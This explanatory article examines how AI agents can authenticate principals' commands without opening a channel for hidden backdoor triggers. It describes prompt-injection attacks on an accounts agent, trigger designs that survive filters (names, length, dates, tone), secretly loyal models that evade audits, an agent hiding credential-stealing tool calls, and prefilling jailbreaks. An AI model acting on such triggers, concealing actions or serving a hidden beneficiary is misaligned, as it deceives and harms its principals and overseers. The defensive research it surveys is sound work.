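# Authenticating Commands to AI Agents Without Opening a Channel for Hidden Triggers

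## Why commands and hidden triggers look alike to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions such as sending mail, running code or moving money, while a plain chatbot only returns text. Its principals are the people and organizations entitled to give it orders. A command is an instruction meant to make the agent act, as opposed to data it only reads. Authenticating a command means establishing that it came from the principal named as its sender and that nobody altered it on the way.

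Conventional computer systems have had good tools for authenticating commands for decades, but AI agents make it a problem again for two reasons. A language model receives commands through the same channel as every email and web page it processes, and anyone who influences its training may be able to leave a hidden reaction to a chosen phrase in its weights. Defences that destroy the trigger phrase tend to destroy the proof of identity too, because both are unusual bits of text.

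### One order, from the manager to the bank

Suppose a manager types "pay invoice 17" to a company's accounts agent. The application, meaning the ordinary software around the model, puts a system prompt before those words, in which the company's developers describe the agent's job ("pay approved suppliers only"). It also adds descriptions of the available tools, such as one that opens files and one that transfers money. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names the file tool and the invoice. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the application then runs the code and sends the model a second request containing the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's tool call and the tool's output. So when the model produces the call that transfers the money, the supplier's invoice is in the same input as the manager's order.

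That input is one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes as numbers. OpenAI's openai-harmony package, for example, renders a system message, a developer message and a user message into a single list of tokens. Special marker tokens show where each message begins and whose it is supposed to be. But the markers are tokens too, and a model gives them only as much weight as it was trained to. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that style outweighed the marker. The models represented text that sounds like a user as user text, even inside a tool result.

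Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database instructions into a web form and the database executes them. Parameterised queries fixed SQL injection by ensuring that the database engine never interprets a form entry as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because they have no separate categories for data and instructions and only predict the next token. The post calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into using its greater ones.

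In a prompt injection attack, someone without authority exploits this by placing text in the agent's input to get the agent to obey it. For example, the supplier who sent invoice 17 could add a line in small print asking for the "overdue balance" to go to a second account.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this attack. An agent works through 97 ordinary user tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and Slack workspace, where an attacker has planted text in the emails, files and web pages it has to read. Pairing user tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 security cases. After each run, fixed code inspects the environment to determine whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. The benchmark reports the share of user tasks solved with no attack present, the share of cases solved correctly under attack without harmful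 side effects, and the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved, called the attack success rate.

One of AgentDojo's banking tasks closely resembles the manager's order. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one attacker goal in the same suite is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Removing the agent's dangerous tools would not solve this, because the agent needs the transfer tool to pay the bill. In 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack.

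The 2024 scores are out of date, but researchers still use the benchmark. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it has over 900 combinations of task and attack, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to test 13 models from six providers. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, adds longer workflows and helpful third-party instructions, according to *StepGuard* (2026). The helpful instructions matter because an agent that ignored all instructions in documents would be safe from injection but would do its job poorly.

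AgentDojo's standard attack text also shows that a claim of identity inside the token sequence is weak evidence of who wrote it. The text is written as an important message from the user, with a request to do the malicious task first, and ends with "Signed," and the user's name. Debenedetti and colleagues tested variations of the name on GPT-4o. The attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases with no name, 46.1% with the correct name, and only 23.2% with a wrong name. The model's reaction to a mismatch amounts to a crude identity check, but anyone who has seen the victim's email address can pass it.

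### What a real proof of origin consists of

Cryptography offers something better than a typed name. A few terms from it recur in every proposal for authenticating commands.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short value of fixed length, 256 bits for the common SHA-256. Finding two messages with the same hash is infeasible, so the value works as a fingerprint of the message. But it doesn't show who sent the message, because an attacker who changes "invoice 17" to "invoice 71" can compute the new hash too.

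A message authentication code, or MAC, closes that hole with a secret key that sender and receiver share. The sender computes a check value from the key and the message, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares. The usual construction, HMAC, applies a hash function H twice:

HMAC(k, m) = H((k ⊕ opad) ‖ H((k ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here k is the key, padded to the length of the hash function's input block, and m is the message. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, ‖ joins them end to end, and opad and ipad are fixed constants. Without k, nobody can produce the right MAC for a new message. But anyone who can check a MAC can also make one, so the receiver could forge the manager's orders.

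Digital signatures remove that weakness by using two keys. The manager computes a signature σ = Sign(sk, m) with a private key sk. Anyone with the matching public key pk, which need not be secret, can run Verify(pk, m, σ) to accept or reject the signature. However, if someone resent a signed "pay invoice 17" message the next day, its signature would still be valid, and the company might pay twice. The sender therefore includes a nonce, a value used only once, in the signed message, and the receiver rejects any message whose nonce it has seen before.

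All this establishes who sent a message and that it is intact. Authorization is the separate question of whether the sender may order this particular action. An intern's signed order to pay out €400,000 can be authentic and still be one the company should refuse.

An HMAC based on SHA-256 usually appears in an agent's input as a string of 64 characters, all digits or letters from a to f, with no meaning in any language. A good password looks similar, and so can a hidden trigger. An agent therefore can't easily tell from a string's appearance whether it authenticates a command or triggers hidden behavior.

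### The dilemma

A backdoor is a hidden link, trained into a model, between an input pattern called the trigger and a behaviour. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing does not find the backdoor. The talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a trigger that only the attacker knows, which for a language model "might be a secret password".

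An attacker can install a hidden trigger by adding a small amount of text to a model's training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also describe a case outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories in 2025. DeepSeek's R1 model then trained on that text, which allowed users to get past the model's safety guardrails.

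An approved password and a malicious trigger are both patterns that rarely appear by accident, and both change what the agent does next. They differ in who knows about them, who approved them and what they permit, but the agent cannot learn any of this from the characters alone. Some researchers call an approved hidden reaction a "positive backdoor". In *Position*, Li and Kim (2026) propose replacing that label with a neutral one, "Secret Alignment", for every trigger-activated hidden behaviour. They would also presume any protective use of such behaviour insecure until rigorous evaluation shows otherwise. One use they examine is a password that the model itself checks before it releases restricted knowledge.

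A filter that checks only the agent's input can block a hidden trigger by deleting or scrambling every string of its kind, but a genuine credential is the same kind of string, so the principal's proof of identity fails too. If the filter lets such strings through to keep the credential intact, the trigger also gets through.

A filter can tell a command from a hidden trigger if its designer gives it information from outside the text, such as a list of approved credentials or a public key. But a filter that uses this information has already authenticated the command, so there is little reason to show the model the credential at all. This is the idea behind gates, which are ordinary software that checks commands outside the model.

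In practice, hidden triggers can be harder to filter out than legitimate commands, because an attacker can give a trigger any form. A credential, such as a signature, has to be hard to guess, so it looks random and is easy for a filter to spot. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, the trigger is a style of code comment typical of American programmers, or a unique variable name. A filter that targets random-looking strings would remove every signature but leave the code comments.

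Requiring the special string to be a real signature does not separate commands from hidden triggers either, because a trigger can itself be a signature. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications, and the firm builds a signature check into it. If an applicant pays the firm, it slightly alters the application, changing as little as the last digits of the requested sum, so that it carries a valid signature under the firm's key. The classifier then approves the loan. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who can only submit inputs and watch outputs cannot feasibly find even one application on which the backdoored classifier and the honest one disagree, and that even someone who has collected altered applications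 cannot produce a new one.

The theorem concerns classifiers, and this particular construction is not guaranteed to stay hidden from an inspector who reads the weights. But it does show that the firm's backdoor is a sound authentication system, and that its only flaw is that the bank never agreed to it.

### Four adversaries

How much any mechanism achieves depends on whom it has to stop, and four adversaries call for different defences.

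The outsider can only insert text into something the agent will read, and has no key or knowledge of a trigger. The supplier with the small print is an outsider. AgentDojo simulates this adversary, so a good score there is not evidence of how an agent would handle the other three adversaries.

The tamperer has influenced the model's training and knows a trigger. Pliny the Liberator did this alone with public tools. Banerjee and Aarne expect more from nation-states and company insiders, and also list terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents. A tamperer still has to get the trigger in front of the model, and may do so the same way an outsider would. The words on invoice 17 could then look entirely innocent to a human reader and contain no command.

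A thief who has copied a manager's private key can sign any order, and the signature check will pass it. The remaining defenses are to limit what one key can do and to cancel a stolen key quickly.

A bad-faith signer is a principal who uses their own key and real authority for an improper end. The main concern in the essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is such people in the leadership of AI companies, together with states that have placed insiders there. Senior executives and technical leads have direct access to training infrastructure and can bypass security and monitoring requirements. The same person could therefore be both tamperer and bad-faith signer, planting the trigger and later signing the orders.

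Checking a command's signature correctly stops an outsider from forging commands. It doesn't stop someone who has stolen the signing key, or an authorized signer acting in bad faith. If someone has tampered with the agent to add a hidden trigger, the check helps only where the triggered behaviour must pass it before doing damage.

### Secret loyalties, with and without a password

A secret loyalty is the most serious thing a tamperer could install. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The literature usually calls that actor the model's "principal", but "hidden beneficiary" is clearer here because "principal" ordinarily means someone entitled to give orders.

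Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note from January of that year, separates three attacks.

The first is a loyalty that a password switches on. The model behaves normally until the password appears in its input, then pursues the beneficiary's goal. In Forethought's scenario, AI systems do nearly all AI research, and an insider slips the password into a code base or a system prompt. Instances that encounter the password pass it to others until most instances carry it, and they then tamper with the training of their successors. A company that screens only outside documents would miss a password in the system prompt, the part of the input it trusts most.

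In the second attack, a model with no hidden goal drops its safeguards when given the password, then helps with whatever instructions follow. The password works like an administrator's login that no administrator issued, so of the three attacks this one most resembles a legitimate credential. Forethought considers it a lot less worrying than the other two but possibly much harder to defend against. An attacker could also use the password on the models that monitor for attacks.

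The third attack is a loyalty that needs no password. The model pursues the beneficiary's interests all the time and decides when to act based on its own understanding of each situation. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the attacker specifies only a goal, rather than fixing a trigger and a behaviour in advance as with a standard backdoor. The model's judgment that conditions are favourable takes the place of the trigger.

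A filter has nothing to catch when the trigger consists of ordinary facts about the task. For example, an accounts agent might be secretly loyal to one supplier, paying it early and overlooking a duplicate bill when the sum is too small for anyone to check. The supplier's name, the amount and the absence of a reviewer together trigger this behaviour. The agent needs the name and the amount from the invoice to do its job, and rewording the invoice would preserve them. The absence of a reviewer may not appear in any one passage.

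Experiments have so far produced something between the fixed password and the permanent loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three Qwen-2.5 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to encourage users towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician. The models were trained to do this when there was evidence that the user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, with no fixed phrase required. The loyalty activated in about 70% of the conversations that met this condition and in at most 2.5% of those that did not. It was harder to install than an ordinary backdoor. Its training set held some 60,000 conversations, whereas a fixed trigger trained under matched conditions worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 samples.

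Lamerton and Roger then audited the models from the outside with five questioning techniques. These detected nothing in any trained model until the auditors knew who the beneficiary was, even when they knew the activating condition. Once the auditors knew the beneficiary, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time. Forethought had guessed in January that such audits "could probably catch a secret loyalty" in the models of the day, which now looks too optimistic for narrow loyalties. The result does not carry over directly to the third of Forethought's attacks, because these models were small and had a single crude behaviour, and a loyalty that is always active would give auditors more chances to observe it.

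## Filtering and rewriting inputs to remove triggers

A company that can't rule out a backdoor by auditing its model can try to keep the trigger from reaching the model. Sanitization means filtering, deleting or rewriting an agent's input before the model processes it. Researchers developed some sanitization methods to destroy backdoor triggers and others to remove injected commands. A method that works well for one purpose may be useless for the other.

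### What a trigger can depend on

*Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, sorts backdoor attacks into those with one fixed trigger, those that need several triggers together, and "triggerless" ones activated by the meaning or grammar of the input. Sorting them more finely, by the input property that the model reacts to, helps in judging filters.

The simplest triggers are exact strings. Many experiments use "cf", which looks out of place in any sentence. An ordinary sentence also works. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested "Make sure the code is correct." as a trigger on models that write Verilog, a language for designing chips.

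A trigger can also be the topic of a user's request. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) presents an attack in which an agent's hidden behaviour starts when a user mentions the drug donepezil, or the streaming terms OBS, Twitch and RTMP together. The agent then gathers the user's stored data and sends it to the attacker in web requests that look like ordinary searches. A filter that deleted "donepezil" from a question about the drug would also delete what the user was asking about.

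Stylistic triggers are harder to identify, because no particular word has to appear. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote about 1% of a model's training examples in a chosen emotional tone, such as hostile and urgent, while keeping the meaning. Their backdoors worked more than 98% of the time on four models of about 7 billion parameters.

A trigger can be the length of the input rather than any of its words, as in *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026). A language model needs each token's position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and these positions also give it information about length. About 90 poisoned training samples were enough for an average success rate of 91%. To check that position was the cause, Wen and colleagues tripled the spacing between the position numbers in inputs well under the length threshold, without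 changing the words. The backdoor then activated every time.

A trigger based on conversation length can activate with no attacker present. In one test, the model was supposed to email the conversation history to an outside address once the conversation grew long enough. It did so correctly in 1% of trials under 500 tokens and 75% of trials over 700, though the longer group had only 32 trials.

Finally, a trigger can be a date, an event or another fact about the agent's situation. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an attack in which an agent behaves correctly until the system date reaches a chosen year. From then on, it makes a second tool call alongside the legitimate one to steal credentials. The agent did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and its visible reply never mentioned the second call. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the triggers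 are values in routine fields of the system prompt, such as a user location of Reykjavik or an IP address in a certain range.

Attackers can combine trigger conditions. Wen and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when the input began with "cf" and was long enough. A tester who tried "cf" only on short prompts would not see the misbehavior.

### Deleting unlikely words

ONION, a defence by Qi and colleagues, assumes that a trigger makes a sentence less fluent. It takes in a message and gives back the same message without its most suspicious words. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) explains the calculation. A small language model such as GPT-2 computes the perplexity of the whole sentence, p₀, which is high when the model finds the text hard to predict. It then computes the perplexity pᵢ of the sentence with the i-th word removed. The suspicion score of that word is

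fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

and ONION deletes words whose score is above a threshold. In "please pay cf invoice 17", removing "cf" makes the sentence much more predictable, so "cf" goes.

Odd words like "cf" are easy to detect, as Yang and colleagues note, but subtler triggers get past filters that look for such words. Liu and colleagues found that their emotional trigger still had a high success rate after word-level filtering. Wen and colleagues ran ONION against a length trigger, and its most aggressive setting lowered the success rate only from 100% to 90.5%. Even this small drop was accidental, because it came from ONION shortening the average input from 100 tokens to about 90, which put some messages back under the trigger's length threshold.

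Another limitation of deletion is that it suits only single-word triggers, according to *Probe before You Talk* (2025). But it would probably remove a random-looking credential, such as an HMAC, before anything else.

### Paraphrasing and retokenizing

A paraphraser rewords a message, for example by translating it into German and back. This is meant to remove any trigger while preserving the message's meaning.

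Paraphrasing has worked against triggers made of sentence structure, because it changes that structure. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) reports that back-translation and deliberately changing the syntax removed a considerable number of these triggers. Paraphrasing should also work against triggers based on tone, if the paraphraser is instructed to write neutrally. When Liu and colleagues removed the emotion from their rewritten prompts, the model's internal representation of them moved back towards that of the neutral originals.

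Attackers can choose triggers that a good paraphraser will keep. *MemPoison* (2026) attacks agents that rewrite users' messages before storing them in memory. Language models tend to copy names verbatim when they rewrite, so the attack optimises its trigger to look like a name. In an example from *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter model paraphrased the prompt but left the trigger, an emoji, in place, though this is only a single example.

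Triggers that depend on meaning are the hardest to remove by paraphrasing. One of the triggers Yang and colleagues tested is the word "security" in "provide security Verilog module". A faithful paraphrase keeps the word or replaces it with a synonym, which may also activate the backdoor. Paraphrasing can also damage important details in the specification, such as a counter's bit width.

Retokenizing is gentler because it leaves every character alone and changes only how the text splits into tokens, so that "invoice" might reach the model as "inv" and "oice". A model that learned its trigger as one particular token sequence may then fail to recognise it. Retokenizing is also the only operation here that keeps the characters intact, so a signature over the text still verifies. But backdoored models often respond to fragments of their triggers. In one small model that Microsoft researchers backdoored,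 a single vertical bar from a longer trigger was enough to activate the backdoor, and no tokenizer can usefully split a vertical bar. Splitting text into smaller pieces also adds tokens, which could push a harmless message over the threshold of a length trigger.

### Removing text that reads like an instruction

The next two methods target injected commands. Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense*, proposed SIC, which cleans the output of an agent's tools (emails, web pages, files) before the agent sees it. It works like this:

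1. The software appends a harmless control instruction, "I instruct you to clean the windows."
2. A language model rewrites the text to get rid of all instructions. It can mask them with a placeholder, rephrase them as information or delete them. The software can repeat these two steps several times.
3. If the control sentence is still there, the rewriter has failed, perhaps because the attacker's text told it to change nothing. The agent halts.
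4. A model looks for remaining instructions in the whole text, and optionally in smaller chunks. If it finds one, the agent halts. Otherwise the agent receives the cleaned text.

Walter and colleagues tested SIC with masking, a single rewriting pass and no chunks, because extra passes and chunks generally reduced how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. On three of the AgentDojo suites, no standard attack succeeded against a GPT-4o agent.

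The loss of usefulness looks substantial, though they call it minor. With no attack present, the agent solved 55.67% of its tasks with SIC and 79.38% with PromptGuard, a detector that interferes less but let through 26% of one kind of attack. SIC can turn "Please pay the amount" into "Payment can be made", after which some models no longer make the payment, so an accounts agent using one of them could fail at its main task.

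SIC also did worse against an attacker who knew how it worked. Walter and colleagues used a genetic algorithm in which a frontier model repeatedly mutated the injected text. The attack succeeded in 15% of cases, compared with 75% without a defence and 49% with the next best defence. Many of the successful texts contained no commands. Some described a benchmark task with a ready-made tool call inside, some presented a company policy as already in force, and some contained a fake page error and another address for the content.

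*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents Rennervate, which deletes individual tokens instead of rewriting the input. It uses attention, the weights that determine how much each token the model generates draws on each input token. The target model starts to respond to the suspect text, and a small classifier uses the attention from the first 32 response tokens to score each input token as part of an injected instruction or not. Rennervate averages these scores over five neighbouring tokens to smooth out errors, then deletes the flagged tokens and passes on the rest.

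On five open models of about 6 to 8 billion parameters, Rennervate cut attack success from 61–86% to 0.2% or less. To measure how much the cleaning harmed the answers, Zhong and colleagues had a judge compare the models' answers to cleaned text with their answers to text that had never contained an attack. A win rate of 50% would mean no loss, and Rennervate got 44 to 47%. On unfamiliar combinations of tasks, the rate sometimes fell below 10%. The lowest was 1.9%, for one model on grammar correction, where a single misjudged token can spoil the answer.

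Attackers who refined their text by querying the defended system succeeded up to 19% of the time on LLaMA3 and at most 2% on the other four models. An attack on LLaMA2 that used the model's gradients and was built to fool the detector reached 5%. These figures look better than SIC's, but the attacks and models were different. The models tested here are also far behind those that companies deploy in late 2026. Rennervate also needs access to attention weights, so a company that rents its model through an API would have to run a second, open model to do the filtering.

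Neither method has much reason to alter a backdoor trigger such as a drug name or an IP address, because it isn't an instruction. A genuine order is an instruction, so if the manager emails "pay invoice 17" to the agent, SIC will mask it whether or not it carries a valid signature. SIC never sees the order if the manager types it straight to the agent.

The table shows which operations can remove which triggers. Where no experiment has tested a pairing, the entry is inferred from how the operation works.

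| The trigger depends on | Example | What can remove it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| An odd string | "cf" | Deleting unlikely words; paraphrasing; sometimes retokenizing | Fragments may still work |
| An ordinary sentence | "Make sure the code is correct." | Paraphrasing; removing instructions | It is fluent, so deletion misses it |
| A subject or name | "donepezil" | Nothing, without losing content | The task needs the word |
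| Style | A hostile, urgent tone | Paraphrasing into neutral prose | Deletion finds no odd word |
| Input length | 90 tokens or more | Nothing reliably | Every edit can switch it on or off by accident |
| Date or situation | A chosen year; Reykjavik | Removing the field, if the agent can do without it | The agent often needs the field |

### The odds for a passphrase and for a trigger

Suppose the accounts agent accepts a five-word passphrase from the manager, and a tamperer has planted a five-word trigger. Both go through a paraphraser that keeps each word with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all five words survive is

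0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

for the passphrase and the trigger alike. So the filter locks the manager out two times in three and still lets one trigger in three through intact. If the attacker can put the trigger in ten invoices, the chance that at least one intact copy gets through is about 98%.

The comparison is worse in practice, because a backdoor may activate on only some of the five words that the password check requires. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tested random subsets of its tokens. The smallest model reacted to a single token about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reacted at high rates to three or more, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also activated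 the backdoor, and that their position in the prompt made little difference.

If any three of the five words are enough, the trigger's chance of working after the paraphrase is

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

The same filter therefore stops the passphrase 67% of the time and the trigger 6% of the time. A paraphraser that changes more words doesn't help. If it keeps each word with probability 0.5, the passphrase survives 3% of the time and the trigger works 50% of the time. At 0.2, the trigger works only 6% of the time, but the passphrase survives about once in 3,000 attempts, and the manager's actual request has probably been lost too.

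Assuming that every word is equally likely to survive paraphrasing is a simplification that overstates how well the filter works, because an attacker can pick words that paraphrasers tend to keep.

A signed order is even more fragile. Suppose the manager signs "pay invoice 17" and gets the signature σ. Then Verify(pk, "pay invoice 17", σ) accepts. If the paraphraser changes one word, Verify(pk, "settle invoice 17", σ) rejects. The two sentences mean the same thing, but their hashes differ in about half their bits, and verification does not allow partial matches. Signatures need to be this strict, because a check that accepted "settle" for "pay" might also accept 71 for 17.

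The rewriter can also corrupt the check value. If a language model copies each of an HMAC's 64 characters correctly 99% of the time, it copies the whole value correctly only 53% of the time.

### Verify first, then filter

The credential is lost only because the filter gets to it before the check does. The application can avoid this by keeping the message exactly as it arrived and working in this order:

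1. **Verify the original bytes.** Ordinary software checks the signature and the nonce. It has to be the bytes and not the visible text, because a changed line break is enough to make the check fail.
2. **Extract the permitted fields from those same bytes.** For the manager's order these might be an action from a fixed list, an invoice number that must be a whole number, and a short note. The software discards everything else, including the signature, which the model has no use for.
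3. **Filter or rewrite what the model will read.** That means the note, and also the invoice file and anything else the tools bring in.

The credential is no longer needed after the first step, so the filter can be as strict with random-looking strings as its designer likes without removing any proof of identity. The agent may still need some of those strings, such as a bank account number. It should get that number from a verified field or from the company's own list of suppliers.

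There is some evidence that the second step removes triggers as well as clutter. Yang and colleagues use a small model to reduce a chip specification to its functional requirements, so that "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter, the code should be clean" becomes "8-bit synchronous counter". The code-writing model then makes predictions from both versions, and where the predictions differ sharply, the method leans towards those from the short version. Average attack success fell from 89% to about 2%, and the quality of the code held up. Yang and colleagues assume that attackers hide triggers in words the task doesn't need, but accept that a determined attacker might not.

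That assumption limits the whole procedure. A permitted field can itself be the trigger, as the Reykjavik example shows, and a valid signature can't reveal whether a supplier's name triggers hidden behavior in the model. The manager's signature also doesn't cover the supplier's invoice, which the agent has to read with only the imperfect filters above for protection. The order of steps doesn't protect against someone who has stolen the manager's key.

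Paraphrasing the note also creates a new problem, because the agent no longer reads what the manager signed. "Don't pay before Friday" could become "pay by Friday". The agent should therefore use only the verified fields to decide whether and how much to pay.

### Recovering the trigger from the model

Defenders have to use all these filters without knowing what the trigger is. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that tries to find the trigger by examining the model before it is deployed. Bullwinkel and colleagues based it on the observation that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well and can be made to repeat them.

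The scanner first gives the model only the formatting tokens that normally come before a user's message, and collects what the model writes under 510 different sampling settings. It then searches this output for recurring pieces of text, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. Next it puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and scores it on three signs of a trigger: the candidate receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, the model's output becomes less varied, and the output differs from what the model would otherwise have written. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

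Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 models whose trigger produced a fixed sentence, and five of the six whose trigger produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of the 13.

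The scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer who only has API access can't use it. Microsoft says it works best when the trigger leads to a fixed output, and recommends it as only one component of a defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers, and note that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, which would remove one of the scanner's advantages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model and doesn't inspect an agent's external memory.

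Triggers that depend on meaning look like a serious gap. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responds to users who are obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The test didn't run the full scanner, but the texts contained very little for a scanner to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues had an easier task because they already knew what the backdoor did and only had to find what triggered it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model to state its own trigger.

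A company that recovers a trigger would do better to reject the model than to blocklist the string, because many variants may also work. The finding about memorised training data also matters for legitimate passwords. If a password is in the training examples, someone with the weights may be able to extract it in the same way.

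## Passwords and tags that the model itself checks

Verifying a credential in ordinary software keeps it away from the model. Several research groups have instead left the credential in the prompt and relied on the model to recognise it. This takes little extra work because the model already reads the prompt. But the check is then only as reliable as the model's behaviour, which attackers can influence with text alone.

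Some of these groups train a secret phrase into the model's weights. Others put tags or keys in the prompt and tell the model how to treat them.

### A backdoor with an approved owner

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained models to release certain knowledge only to users who have a secret key. The name comes from sudo, the Unix command that lets a user act with an administrator's rights. In the paper's main example, a doctor who supplies the key gets a full answer to a medical question, and anyone else gets a refusal.

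The key is ten tokens picked at random from the model's vocabulary and placed at the start of the system prompt. To teach the model what it means, Liu and colleagues paired each training prompt with a preferred response and a rejected one:

- For a medical question with the key, they preferred a detailed answer to a refusal.
- For a medical question without the key, they preferred a refusal to a detailed answer.
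- For an ordinary question, they preferred a helpful answer to a refusal.

They then used direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. For each example it minimises

L = −log σ( β log [f(y₊ | p) / f₀(y₊ | p)] − β log [f(y₋ | p) / f₀(y₋ | p)] )

Here p is the prompt, y₊ the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one. The model being trained assigns a response probability f, and the original model assigns it f₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can drift from the original. Since the key is the only difference between the two sets of medical prompts, the model learns to answer or refuse depending on whether the key is present.

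An attacker installs a backdoor in much the same way, with examples that link a trigger to one behaviour and its absence to another. Liu and colleagues write that their key "is designed as a backdoor trigger". The key is legitimate because the model's owner chose the phrase and approved what it unlocks, but the weights contain no record of that approval. An auditor who discovers the link would have to ask the owner whether it was approved. A company that plants several approved backdoors may also find it harder to notice an unapproved one.

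In SudoLM's first tests, Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, correctly answered or refused 99.7% of the questions in the medical experiment. A second experiment used invented biographies of 200 authors and protected the facts about a tenth of them. Accuracy was between 94.8% and 98.1%, depending on the model. But a model that ignored the key and always refused the protected questions would have scored 90.9%, because most of the test questions were about unprotected authors.

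An attacker can't realistically guess the key, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ possible keys. Liu and colleagues tried 30 wrong keys of 5, 10 or 20 random tokens, and the model refused every time. This doesn't establish their conclusion that only an exact match works, because a random wrong key shares almost no tokens with the right one. A better test would leave out or change one token of the real key, since many backdoored models respond to fragments of their triggers.

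Even if the match were exact, the key would be a much weaker credential than a signature. All authorised users share the same key, so it can't identify which doctor is asking. It contains no nonce, so anyone who sees it once can reuse it until the owner retrains the model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed key is a problem where credentials must be updated often.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, used a secret phrase to keep a model safe when a company lets customers fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own examples. Li and Kim call this method SafeTrigger. Customers can use fine-tuning to remove a model's safety training. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 94.9% of harmful test questions.

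With SafeTrigger, the company adds 11 examples of proper refusals to the customer's training data, each beginning with the same 150 random tokens. It then includes those tokens in the system prompt of every later request. The model then answered 3.6% of harmful questions, compared with 34.9% when the same 11 examples were used without the secret tokens. The effect was smaller on GPT-3.5, where the share of harmful questions answered fell from 75.6% to 14.9%.

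SafeTrigger doesn't authenticate the user. The company's software supplies the phrase and the user never sees it, so the phrase should be harder to steal than a key that doctors have to handle. But the customer controls most of the data that shapes how the model reacts to the phrase.

### What jailbreaks and further training did to the lock

Li and Kim published an independent evaluation of both methods in May 2026. They mostly used Llama2-7B and its chat version, which date from 2023, so the exact failure rates may not apply to current models. They also rebuilt SudoLM because they found no official code, and their version may differ from the original. Their version scored 93.0% in the medical experiment and 67.4% on the invented authors.

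They then tried a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what it was trained to refuse. They used prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of a cooperative answer and the model continues from there. Without the key, the medical model had revealed protected knowledge in response to 0.27% of direct questions. Prefilling raised this bypass rate to 45.73%. For the author model, it raised the rate from 66.94% to 85.56%.

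The jailbreak works because the medical knowledge stays unencrypted in the weights, and the training only makes a refusal more likely when the key is missing. An attacker who can get the model past the first few words of its reply doesn't need the key.

Li and Kim also point out that the model has to decide whether a question is about a protected subject before the key matters, and that the line between protected and public subjects is vague. With equal amounts of public and medical training data, their model wrongly refused about 9% of legitimate questions. Tripling the public data reduced this to about 6%, but a slightly larger share of the answers it gave were ones it should have withheld.

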